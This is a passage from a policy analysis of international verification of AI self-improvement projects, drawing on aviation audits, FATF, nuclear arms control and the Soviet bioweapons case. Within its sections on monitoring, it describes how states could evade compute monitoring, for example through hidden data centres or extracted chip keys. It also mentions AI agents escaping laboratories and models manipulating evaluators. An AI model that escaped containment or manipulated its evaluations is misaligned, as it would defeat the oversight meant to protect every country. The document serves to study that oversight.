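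The proposal appeals to the leading AI states mainly because it protects secrets. National agencies would deal with the developers and act as a "firewall" between them and the international body. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, reporting it to an international regulator could reveal it to rivals. Trager and colleagues therefore think it might be enough for the national regulator to know until the method begins to spread. But a sudden tenfold gain is among the things that states worried about self-improvement would most want to know about.

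In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) treat auditing countries as a middle course between letting states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, and subjecting large data centres to inspections similar to the IAEA's. They expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and suggest rewarding participation with access to AI technology or computing power. They think it would be "highly difficult to implement adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides", though rivals might share an interest in safety.

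Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI states would soon license developers or do something similar. The United States has not, so an auditor applying the proposed standards in December 2026 would have to fail it for lack of a law, however good CAISI's tests were. The EU doesn't require permission to train a model either. Certification would therefore require new national laws before anyone could audit how well regulators applied them.

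### How international aviation audits work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. It does not audit airlines. An audit starts with information that the state submits online, which ICAO uses to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. The auditors then work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. If the state can't produce enough evidence on a question, ICAO marks it unsatisfactory and issues a finding. The state's score is simple to calculate:

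score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Each question concerns one of eight elements of oversight. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives these average scores for 159 countries, in percent:

| Element of oversight | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Organisation and functions of the authority | 60.8 | 72.6 |
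| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and approvals | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance after approval | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Countries do better at writing aviation law than at getting safety problems fixed, where they have barely improved in ten years. AI regulators would probably show the same pattern, since a legislature can pass a statute faster than an agency can hire people who know how to test containment. ICAO's overall score also gives every question equal weight, so a regulator with good paperwork and one serious gap can score well. ICAO now calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

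ICAO has no fixed interval between audits. It chooses countries by their earlier results, their air traffic and their progress on known problems. From 2022 to 2024 it carried out 36 audits and six narrower ones, along with visits and remote checks to confirm that countries had fixed particular faults. At 12 full audits a year, auditing all 193 members would take 16 years. ICAO had 114 auditors at the end of 2024, and relies on experts lent by governments, including those of China and the United States. It also postponed ten activities in those three years at governments' request. Under its current procedures, ICAO can respond to repeated requests for delay by formally demanding information, and eventually by publishing a safety concern.

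A low score brings no automatic penalty, but anyone can look it up in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. The most serious result is a "significant safety concern", which ICAO issues when a state lets a company that fails the minimum requirements keep using an approval, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO sends the details to every member, and each government decides what to do. At the end of 2024, nine of these concerns remained unresolved in six countries, including Russia (ICAO, 2025). ICAO has therefore been willing to fault a major power, but it could not make it correct the problem.

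### How the United States rates foreign regulators

The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* uses the same eight elements but carries a direct penalty. The FAA assesses an unrated country when one of its airlines applies to fly to the United States or to carry passengers under an American airline's flight code. FAA assessors meet the foreign regulator, review its records and talk to officials of the country's airlines (Federal Register, 2000). They present their findings, and the country can show what it has since corrected. The FAA then places the country in Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards or Category 2 if it does not.

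Airlines from a Category 2 country can continue their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Under a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA now applies part of this penalty before it knows whether the country's regulator is sound. Once it notifies the regulator of concerns serious enough for a reassessment, it freezes the country's flights and code-sharing at their current levels and stops accepting the regulator's approvals under any mutual aviation agreement. An AI agreement could similarly freeze a country's imports of advanced chips while auditors investigated its regulator.

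The FAA reviews the risks for each rated country at least once a year but reassesses only the countries that concern it. After two years without regular safety contact, it considers a country's rating unreliable and removes the country from its list. A rating of an AI regulator would go out of date much sooner.

When the programme began, the FAA found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it assessed. By 2022, 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA called "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness". This is reasonable evidence that governments will improve a regulator to gain access to a valuable market. But the percentage excludes countries that the FAA has dropped for inactivity, and those that remain have the most reason to prepare for an assessment. It also measures compliance with the standard rather than accidents.

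### Peer review against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, has governments assess one another's controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries study a country's laws, visit it, and question its officials and banks. FATF members then discuss the experts' report and adopt it. The country gets one set of grades for how well its rules match the FATF's 40 recommendations, and another for how well its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. The second set is meant to identify countries that have good laws but don't use them.

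The last full round of these evaluations took about ten years, and the FATF has since moved to a six-year cycle. It can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and monitor them more closely while they carry out an agreed plan. It puts the worst on a "black list" and asks governments to take extra precautions against them. The FATF can't fine anyone, but banks treat business with a listed country as riskier, which makes it slower and more expensive. Ho and colleagues point out that many non-member states adopt the FATF's standards because they see doing so as in their own interest.

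Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, compared with 36 percent in 2012. They add in a footnote that trends in money laundering, and therefore the FATF's effectiveness, are inherently hard to assess. The figures therefore show that governments changed their rules, but not whether money laundering fell. An AI auditor would have much the same difficulty, because it would not learn of a near miss inside a laboratory unless the developer or the regulator reported it.

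### Whether good scores predict safety

Aviation gives a better test, because airliner crashes don't go unnoticed. ICAO said in a report from around 2011, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that its audit scores correlated with accident rates. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used a regression to compare countries and found that compliance with ICAO's standards was related to fatalities, as were GDP and population. The audits probably measure something real, but a correlation can't show how much of the difference in safety comes from the regulator. A rich country can afford more inspectors, and its airlines can afford newer aircraft.

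The long-term trend is harder to interpret. Trager and colleagues count 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding treaty, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. The decline is encouraging for international standards in general, but ICAO did not audit anyone for the first 55 of those 75 years. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected had the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 continued. It credits the improvement to the audits together with better technology and other safety measures, which seems fair, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audits.

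Between 2014 and 2024, 50 of ICAO's repeat audits gave the regulator a higher score than the previous audit had, by 21 points on average, while 39 gave a lower score, by 15 points on average. ICAO takes this as a sign that audits help, but 44 percent of the repeat audits gave a lower score. Some of the changes may come from different auditors rather than from the regulators themselves. Either way, a certificate from several years ago would be weak evidence of an AI regulator's present condition.

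### A sound regulator and the wrong decision

A regulator can deserve its certificate and still be wrong about the project that matters most. The FAA, for example, had decades of experience when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA also doesn't let its ratings of other countries settle individual cases. Its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) put China in Category 1 in April 2025, but under the 2017 procedures the FAA would still review a new type of Chinese airliner itself, because the rating covers how China oversees its airlines and not how it certifies designs. An AI regulator's certificate would have similar limits, since a regulator that has tested chatbots well might have no experience with fully automated research.

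Defenders of certification can reply that auditors can check a regulator's decisions as well as its laws and procedures. They can pick past approvals at random, obtain the evidence behind them and judge each case again. ICAO's auditors already need to look at actual approvals to discover that a state has let a bad one stand. If auditors find the regulator's past decisions sound, other countries have better reason to trust its next one.

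The advantage of auditing a regulator depends on how many decisions it has made. In the earlier example, a poor regulator passes half of the bad projects, but about 88 percent of its approvals are still correct. If auditors re-examined ten of those approvals without making a mistake, they would have a 29 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. With 50 approvals, that chance would fall to 0.2 percent. An aviation authority issues enough licences and certificates for a sample of 50, but an AI regulator may have approved only a handful of advanced self-improvement projects.

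Auditors could learn more from a few cases by planting faults. They might build a mock laboratory with ten hidden routes to the internet and ask the regulator to inspect it. If the regulator misses half of such faults, and each is equally hard to find, it has only about one chance in a thousand of finding all ten. Such a test would measure false passes much more directly than a search through old files. However, the test would cover only faults the auditors had thought of, and inspectors who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

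Re-examining real approvals would also weaken the proposal's secrecy. To judge again whether a laboratory had contained its agents, the auditors would need network plans, logs and perhaps the software that controls the agents' access, all of which the national firewall is supposed to keep from foreigners. The auditors could read them on the regulator's premises and take no copies, but anyone able to judge the evidence could also remember a useful idea. Avoiding the evidence would be safer for the developer, but other countries would learn less from the audit.

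Auditing a regulator does not stop its government from overruling it. Auditors can check whether the law protects officials from dismissal and whether ministers have interfered before. But a government that respected its regulator's decisions on nine ordinary projects might overrule its decision on a tenth because that project promised a lead over a rival. A treaty could require the regulator to send its finding to other states at the same time as to its own government. Those states would then know if the project went ahead despite a failed condition, though they would still need a way to stop it.

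A government could also move the project outside the regulator's oversight. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI and leave out systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, because companies were doing most of the advanced work and arms control is slow. But Schwab and colleagues (2026) report that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the jurisdictions they studied. Governments often regulate this work through unpublished rules, so an outsider can't distinguish a secret rule from no rule. Auditors could find no fault with the civilian regulator and still learn nothing about a self-improvement project run by the military. The IAIO could reduce this gap by tracking who owns advanced chips and where they are, which is an optional part of the proposal. If a country had far more chips than its licensed data centres could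 account for, the auditors would have a reason to ask questions.

### When one failure could harm every country

The aviation system can tolerate weak regulators because the harm from each is limited. A weak regulator mainly endangers people who fly on its country's airlines or through its airports, and other governments can keep those airlines out. This gives the regulator time to improve, so ICAO can accept an average audit score of 69 percent. Keeping out a country's AI products would offer much less protection, because an agent that escaped from a laboratory in an uncertified country could still attack computers in certified ones. If the country had been certified, withdrawing its certificate after the escape would not help.

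The standard for a certificate would therefore have to be far higher than in aviation. Suppose five countries host advanced self-improvement projects, and each country's certified regulator has a 1 percent chance per year of wrongly passing a project that then causes a worldwide disaster. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 40 percent. Reducing that to 1 percent would require each regulator's yearly chance of such a mistake to be about 1 in 5,000. No audit could demonstrate a rate that low from the few decisions an AI regulator will have made.

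The great powers may also be less willing to cooperate on AI than they were on aviation. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have had broadly compatible interests in aviation and nuclear power but have divergent interests in AI. A government might see an audit as a chance to learn about a rival's companies. It might also want the rival to fail the audit for commercial reasons, especially if failure brought a trade ban. The proposal gives the most advanced AI states a larger say on the organisation's board, which could help persuade them to join but would also make the organisation less likely to find against them.

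Certification could still handle the many ordinary projects, where a mistake would be local and rechecking every case would waste skilled people's time. A small class of self-improvement projects, defined by computing power or by how much of the research AI does, would also need direct international checks. Trager and colleagues allow for this because some states could make monitoring of individual firms a condition of trade, but they warn that it would be controversial and might make ordinary certification less valuable. Most projects in that class would be American or Chinese, so the two governments would again have to decide whether to let foreign inspectors in.

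## The case against relying on a rival's regulator

The United States and China could avoid arguing about the quality of each other's regulators by giving their findings no weight. A finding is useful evidence only if the regulator would have reported something else if the project had failed. Suppose Washington thinks, before it hears from the Chinese regulator, that a Chinese project has an 80 percent chance of containing its AI agents. If the regulator would announce a pass for a sound project, and Beijing would make it do the same for an unsound one, Washington's estimate should stay at 80 percent after a pass. The regulator's staff might do excellent work, but Washington would see only what Beijing chose to release. Beijing would have the same problem with CAISI, whose staff have been reporting informally to the White House.

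A rival's finding would still have some uses. If the Chinese regulator announced that a Chinese project had failed, Washington could reasonably believe it, since Beijing would gain little by inventing the failure. Washington could also use a declaration that names a data centre to decide where to look. But neither use requires Washington to believe the regulator when it says a project is safe. During the Cold War, the superpowers limited their nuclear weapons on roughly this basis.

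### How the superpowers checked each other

Until 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union checked their nuclear weapons agreements from outside, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each side counted the other's missile silos and submarines with its own satellites, and the treaties protected the satellites' view. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, such as satellites, and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two parties.

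Satellites couldn't check everything. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying the inspectors might do. Neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

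The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 brought in inspectors. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under the later START treaties, each side declared the number, type and location of its long-range weapons, then checked the other's declarations with satellites and visits. In the two-sided treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases.

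According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors missed serious violations. That record would not include violations that nobody discovered. Inspections also needed the continuing consent of the inspected country. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* how Russia halted inspections under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before.

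Inspectors at Votkinsk only had to recognise missiles, not assess whether the Soviet Union managed them safely, so they could do without a Soviet regulator's judgement. This is also the main reason to doubt that their method would work for AI self-improvement.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best-known case for distrusting a rival's word comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to the US Congress, describes how a British draft provided for on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. At the end of 1971, months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

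The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to the health and agriculture ministries, and others to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. When anthrax spores escaped in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 68 people, Soviet authorities said the victims had eaten tainted meat. Anyone who relied on that national finding would have concluded there had been no leak.

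The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main laboratories and defected to Britain in October 1989. He described an effort about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it while denying it to them. Soviet military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev, so even an honest civilian regulator might have passed on a false account. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised access to the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

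A government that had given up its weapons programme could not prove it either. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but American agencies kept sending Moscow false messages that the programme continued in secret, until officials stopped them in 1971. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book Leitenberg co-wrote, the messages may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, they did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

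The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a promise without inspection can fail completely, but it is weaker evidence against national findings that outsiders have tested. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union had no independent regulator for outsiders to audit. According to Harack and colleagues, the great powers accepted a weak treaty partly because they thought secret violations would not seriously threaten them. Few governments would say that about advanced AI. The case also counts against relying on satellites alone, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and Western intelligence badly underestimated the programme for more than a decade.

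### Finding the data centres

A large AI data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory because it uses a great deal of electricity and must get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a site can be before outsiders lose it. They measure size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip:

| Chips | Power | What a satellite would see |
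|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a small building with one stands out. In one test, an automated classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure depends on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

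Electricity records have a similar limit. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, few enough to investigate, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A government could also make a site harder to recognise. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it might build underground, pump the heat into a lake, or put the computers inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment would attract no attention.

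Chip sales provide a separate check. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site of the larger size would be hard to conceal.

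That gap is serious because a hidden site could train a large model, or run many AI research agents, before anyone found it. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 chips complete about 10^25 operations in a month. They would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 53 in less than ten months, and 100,000 chips would reach it in about one.

### Counting chips and watching what they do

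Future chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each new chip and track it to a declared data centre, but existing chips would need a separate count.

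*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers two ways to track the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. Or each chip could answer coded messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the software version of this location check would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, an engineer who extracted a chip's secret key could put the key in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

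Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, propose six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into the AI chips, which could keep a protected record of the programs they run;
- network taps, devices on the cables between chips that compare the traffic with the declared work;
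- analog sensors, such as power meters, which help estimate how much computing took place;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Governments could use the last three soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods offer more detail but are mostly unfinished. For example, Ansari found that the protected mode on current AI chips does not yet work across many chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Software has recognised AI training from power use and other signals with 95 percent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

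Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would do little about self-improvement, because AI research agents also run on finished models and could write code and plan experiments on the permitted groups. Companies are also learning to train over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

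### Repeating a sample of the work

A developer could show that its declarations are true by letting a rival repeat some of the computing. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the code and data that produced the next version. It gives the rival a cryptographic commitment to each record, a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. The rival later picks random stretches of the training. The developer must then produce the original records, and a computer repeats each stretch to check whether it leads from one saved version to the next.

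The developer won't want its rival to see the records, and the rival won't trust a computer that the developer controls. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard. The records would be checked inside it, and only the result would be released.

Suppose the developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 1 percent of them. If the neutral data centre repeats 300 segments chosen at random, it has about a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one false one. The check uses 3 percent of the original computing, so for a run of 10^26 operations it would occupy 1,000 chips for nearly three months. That would be fast enough to punish a violation but perhaps not to prevent one. The engineers must also allow for small differences between honest repetitions without letting a developer design false records that pass.

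Like any audit of logs, this would miss undeclared work, so the two sides would still need to account for the remaining chip-hours and search for hidden sites.

### How soon any of this could work

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms rapidly raise what a given amount of computing can do, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. Given those assumptions, five years is fairly optimistic. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after the same effort.

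They are most hopeful about devices outside the chips, such as network equipment, which engineers might design, build and install in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years, and nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. China would therefore have to worry about what Nvidia had built into its chips, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years before enough chips have them. If the work began now, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

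MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study, published in March 2026, says that in-person inspections could begin almost immediately. Protection against tampering cannot yet withstand a determined state, and evaluators still cannot keep up with what AI systems can do. Scher and Thiergart thought that one device that attaches to existing chips could be ready in less than two years, but that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. They assume strong political will and expect the cheaters to be well-resourced governments. MIRI has a clear position of its own, since it believes that building powerful AI under current conditions will most likely kill everyone.

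These forecasts broadly agree, but they are not fully independent. Scher and one of the RAND paper's authors also contributed to the Oxford report. Harack's group and MIRI both describe what engineers could build if governments wanted it, so their forecasts are not evidence that governments do want it.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An inspector who lives beside a data centre, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, needs fewer sophisticated devices. But this access brings back the risk of spying. Daley warns that better technology can also increase that risk, because the records that show compliance may reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. The inspected government then restricts the data, its rival has more doubts and asks for more access, and the risk of spying rises again.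 Harack and colleagues think privacy-preserving computing can ease this conflict, but nobody has yet tested it at full scale against a hostile state.

They also conclude that outside observation alone cannot verify rules on computing, because the same chips can do almost any job. Rivals would therefore still need each other's cooperation, even though they could do without each other's regulators.

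### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the United States and China can still cooperate because neither government wants to lose control of its own AI. Wagman led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, so she has worked with governments that had to check one another. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on the development steps they would slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual increases in computing.

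She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim would be to make cheating detectable enough, and costly enough, that each side prefers to comply. In a simple version of this argument, a government gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses L if its rival catches it in time. Cheating stops paying when the chance of detection is greater than:

G ÷ (G + L)

If successful cheating is worth 10 and the penalty for being caught is 30, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If a secret lead is worth 100, the required chance rises to 77 percent. A government that expected a decisive and permanent lead might cheat at almost any level of monitoring. Daley similarly argues that a leader confident of a lasting advantage has little reason to join an agreement. Detection must also come early, because a rival that discovers a finished model after someone has copied it has little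 left to stop.

Wagman gives a convincing reason not to wait for trust, but checking some of her warning signs would mean relying on a national regulator. Satellites and chip counts can help reveal a large increase in computing, but not how much research AI agents are doing or whether a model has tried to manipulate its evaluators. Someone inside the laboratory has to discover those things. Wagman notes that independent evaluators inside companies would not settle what happens between rivals, and if those evaluators answer to one government, the other is again relying on its rival's findings.

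### What a record of computing leaves out

These methods can show where computing happens, roughly how much and, with enough cooperation, what kind of work it is. They do not show whether an automated research programme is safe or stays within its approved terms, and neither do an international inspector's accounts of chip-hours. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and say that states would need a separate analysis of whether a rule they can verify reduces the risk.

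Better algorithms create a further difficulty. A human or AI researcher may discover a more efficient training method through small experiments on a few chips. The method might fit in a short file, and a developer could then use it in an approved run of exactly the declared size. The computing records could look normal even though the resulting model would be more capable than either government expected.

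Progress of this kind also makes hidden sites more useful. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, a project that required 10,000 chips at the start would need 1,250 after three years. Satellites might find a site with 10,000 chips but would probably miss one with 1,250. Successful self-improvement could reduce the number of chips needed even faster, so satellite monitoring would become less effective as it became more important.

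### A cap on computing

Supporters of direct verification can reply that states should choose a rule they can check. If a treaty banned training above a certain size, nobody would need to ask a Chinese or American regulator whether a project was safe. Negotiators would make the difficult judgement once, when they set the limit, and inspectors would then count chips and operations.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with fixed limits of this kind. One would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. This thousandfold range shows how little the proposals agree on where danger begins. Two of them would also limit the speed of a cluster to 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 10,000 or 100,000 H100s at full speed. Even the lower limit is close to the size of cluster that satellites can find if nobody hides it. The strictest proposal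 would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, which could fit in almost any building.

A limit on speed suits self-improvement better than a limit on training runs, because it also restricts how many research agents can work at once. Under a limit on training runs, a company could still fill its data centres with agents running an existing model. Ansari lists other ways round a limit on training runs, including further training of a finished model and transferring a larger model's abilities to a smaller one.

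The cap would limit projects by size, however safely they were run, so it would stop a large medical project that was well contained and allow a small reckless one. It would also replace the agreement that states had set out to make, under which AI could improve AI if the project met approved conditions. Governments might accept these drawbacks if they thought the danger was great enough and could not agree on whose safety judgement to believe.

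The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. A treaty could fix the schedule in advance, for example by halving the limit every year, so that no regulator's opinion was needed. But the schedule would be too strict if progress slowed and too loose if automated research sped it up. To adjust it, the two governments would need to know how much more their AI developers could do with the same chips, and most of the evidence about that is inside the laboratories.

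## Whether another country can check a finding about self-improvement

A foreign reviewer with access to a laboratory still needs to know which of the regulator's findings it could check there. Relying on a finding is safer when others can reproduce it, because the regulator then risks being found out if it passes a bad project. The reviewer also learns something from each repeated check about how often the regulator passes bad projects.

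A reviewer can repeat a finding if it can run the same test on the same system. If it has only the records of the first examination, it can audit the finding. If it has neither, it has to trust the people who made the finding. Counts, such as the amount of computing a project used, are generally the easiest findings to check, followed by test scores, and then judgements such as "these agents are adequately contained". Automated research is a large exception, because nobody has settled how to count it.

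### Counting how much research AI does

Inspectors could check a reported amount of computing against chip records and power meters, at least at declared sites. The share of research that AI does leaves no similar physical trace, and the leading developers measure different things.

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed. In its November report on research acceleration, they succeeded on 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours, double the 23 percent it had estimated for March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. Google DeepMind measures how often people are still involved. According to the company's October figures, reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to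 steer or contribute. The company's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen steadily, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress.

OpenAI's 46 percent is a share of the tasks its staff gave to agents, while Google's 12 percent is the share of its code changes that needed no human, and code changes are only part of research. So the figures don't show that OpenAI has automated four times as much as Google.

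A laboratory could truthfully report very different numbers for how much of its research AI does. Suppose it has 1,000 research tasks in a month, and its staff give 400 of them to agents, which finish 184 without help. The agents' success rate is 46 percent, but they complete only 18 percent of all the tasks. If each of those 184 tasks would take a person three hours, and each of the other 816 takes ten, AI does about 6 percent of the work measured in hours. The laboratory would exceed a 20 percent cap on automation by the first measure but not by the other two.

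Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They presumably pick tasks they expect the agents to manage, and harder ones as the agents improve. The success rate could then stay flat or even fall while AI did more and more of the research.

The companies choose these definitions themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy since the previous edition. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a reviewer should be wary of comparing findings made under the two thresholds. Companies also publish their numbers amid arguments about policy. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI described the acceleration of its research at the same time as its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory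 safety rules.

OpenAI's spending may be the easiest for an outsider to audit among the figures it published in November. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A reviewer could convert such usage into chip-hours and compare it with the data centre's records. Spending is a poor measure of achievement, since an agent can use a lot of computing and produce nothing, but the reviewer could use a sudden rise to decide where to look.

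A regulator could do better by defining what counts as a research task and as human help, then letting a foreign reviewer classify a random sample of tasks from the logs. Suppose the regulator and the reviewer each classify the same 200 tasks as mainly human or mainly AI work. The definition is usable if they agree on 190 tasks but isn't much use if they agree on 130, since two people tossing coins would agree on about 100. The exercise would cost little, and governments could do it before they agreed on any limit.

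### What the joint tests found

Test scores have received more attention. The international network of government testers has run several joint exercises, which are the best evidence so far on whether institutes in different countries can test the same systems.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint testing exercise, a pilot on a single model in November 2024. It was meant to begin to clarify how to carry out international testing, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France,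 Kenya and South Korea, but not the United States.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

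The agents did badly on safety, passing about 40 percent of the tests in English, according to results published by UK AISI, the British AI Security Institute. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. A few combinations of model and risk reached 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the earlier exercise on conversation, though the testers warn that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data. Pass rates were only slightly higher in English overall, and in some cases they were lower than in other languages.

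These gaps are between models, languages and kinds of task. They do not show how often two institutes disagree when they separately test the same system, which is what an international reviewer would most like to know. They do show how a national finding could be correct and still mislead. A regulator might test a model in conversation and find that it almost always behaved safely. If the laboratory then used the same model as a research agent, a foreign institute testing the agent might see it fail more often than it passed.

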